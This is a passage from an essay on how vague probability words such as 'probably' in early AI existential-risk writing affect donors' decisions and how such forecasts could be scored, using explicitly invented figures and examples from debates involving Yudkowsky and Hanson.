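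How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reader has to decide. Suppose a donor in 2010 reads that superhuman AI without a Friendly design would probably kill everyone, but cannot tell whether "probably" means 55% or 95%. If the donor thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody builds such a machine, the total risk is either 11% or 19%. The donor could instead spend $1 million on mosquito nets, which they expect to save 500 lives. All these figures are invented, and the calculation counts only the seven billion people then alive.

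| Share of the AI risk that $1 million removes | Expected lives saved if "probably" means 55% | If it means 95% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 77,000 | 133,000 | AI research |
| 1 in 2 million | 385 | 665 | Depends on the meaning |
| 1 in 100 million | 7.7 | 13.3 | Mosquito nets |

AI research is only 1.7 times as valuable under the higher reading as under the lower one. The choice of reading can therefore change the decision only if the values of the two causes are already within a factor of 1.7 of each other. The donor's guess about what the money would achieve varies by a factor of 10,000 in the table, so this donor should put far more effort into that question than into the meaning of "probably".

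But the same ambiguity is much more serious for anyone interested in the chance of survival, which is 45% if "probably" means a 55% chance of catastrophe and 5% if it means 95%. A donor might have to choose between research to prevent an AI catastrophe and a programme to help people adapt to AI, which is useful only if they survive. Let's say the adaptation programme would do five times as much good in the case it is meant for. If "probably" means 55%, adaptation is the better choice, scoring 0.45 × 5, or 2.25, against 0.55 for prevention. If it means 95%, prevention is better, scoring 0.95 against 0.25.

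Some donors would not have been moved by any probability, so telling them whether "probably" meant 55% or 95% would have made little difference. In August 2010 a reader of the GiveWell blog asked whether even the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk. Another reader, Robert Daoust, answered that he still preferred present benefits because they are actual, while risks are only risks.

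For other people, a threshold is enough. In the spring of 2011, in an argument with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping people out were "easily larger than 10%". He added that if somebody could show they were below about 1%, the Institute should drop AI until it had dealt with more realistic dangers. He wrote this just after the period of the main texts, and readers could learn more about his position from it than from any phrase in them, because he gave a rough lower limit and explained what would change his mind. Kruel had been asking for this kind of rough figure.

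With that 1% threshold, it hardly matters whether the donor reads "probably" as 95% or 55%. If a machine without a Friendly design has a 95% chance of causing disaster, the total risk falls below 1% only when the chance that somebody builds one is under about 1.1%. At 55%, the limit is about 1.8%. Anyone who thought such a machine had even a 5% chance of being built would make the same decision on either reading.

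A probability for one outcome can still mislead if the writer ignores the others. In the discussion of Kruel's November post, one commenter argued that a machine with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone was morally equivalent to the certain death of 6.5 million people. Another replied that if the machine also had a 0.2% chance of saving all of humanity, by the same reasoning it would be wrong not to switch it on. Calling both outcomes "possible" could not settle this disagreement, because it depended on how likely each one was.

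### The case for words

Writers who state a risk in words do avoid one kind of dishonesty, because a reader who sees "37%" may imagine a model behind it and remember the figure long after forgetting how weak its basis was. Numbers can also anchor readers' own estimates, as the spun-wheel experiments showed. David Gerard, another commenter on Kruel's post, complained that people who gave probabilities for future technologies could seldom show how they had worked them out. In his view, running a made-up number through a formula doesn't make it any less made up.

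One participant in a later discussion of AI risk found that people who exchange probabilities end up arguing about the figures, although the useful information is in the reasons behind them. If one person says "10%" and another replies "no, 2%", neither learns which step of the argument the other doubts. Goertzel's essay gives no numerical estimate of the risk, but readers can see exactly where he disagrees with the Institute.

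A vague word is enough for some purposes. One of Hanson's readers thought a 1% or even a 0.1% chance of sudden takeoff was unacceptable. The reader would have preferred a plain statement that the risk was appreciable and that studying it deserved money and time. This is reasonable advice for starting a small research programme, but not for deciding how large it should grow or whether governments should restrict AI.

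These arguments support adding words more than they support leaving out numbers. Budescu's results suggest printing a range beside the word as a compromise. If Yudkowsky had written "probably, by which I mean somewhere between 60% and 95%", readers would have been unlikely to mistake the range for a calculation, and they could still have examined his reasons.

### Can "probably" be wrong?

A single event cannot prove either "probably" or "70%" wrong. Many events can, but testing "probably" first requires some idea of how often it should be right. Friedman could show that officials were overconfident in their verbal judgements because he had thousands of them and knew which statements were true, but he still needed some idea of what "almost certain" ought to mean.

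Yudkowsky's warnings concern something that may happen only once. Suppose somebody builds a superhuman AI without a correct Friendly design and nobody is harmed. If he had forecast a 95% chance of harm, he would have given that outcome a 5% chance, and if he had forecast 55%, a 45% chance, so the outcome would count nine times as heavily against the first forecast. A writer who said only "probably" can decide afterwards, perhaps sincerely, that the word meant something closer to 55%.

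Stronger words are easier to refute. One harmless case would disprove the 2001 statement that an unfriendly superhuman AI loose on the Internet is "definitely" a total loss, unless "Friendly" were defined by behavior, so that the harmless machine counted as Friendly. Stating the risk as a percentage would not prevent this relabeling. No number of harmless machines would disprove the 2010 brief's warning that many designs "could cause human extinction."

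People have already tried to judge who was right in the debate with Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges the two men on that debate alone, to avoid picking out their best or worst predictions. One commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgement on most of the questions, though on a few one man already looked clearly wrong.

The figures Hanson and Yudkowsky gave in November 2008 will be easier to score than a risk stated only in words. If we treat Hanson's 1% and Yudkowsky's 70% as forecasts of the same event, a sudden takeoff before 2108 would favour Yudkowsky by 70 to 1. A century without one would favour Hanson by 0.99 to 0.30, or about 3.3 to 1.
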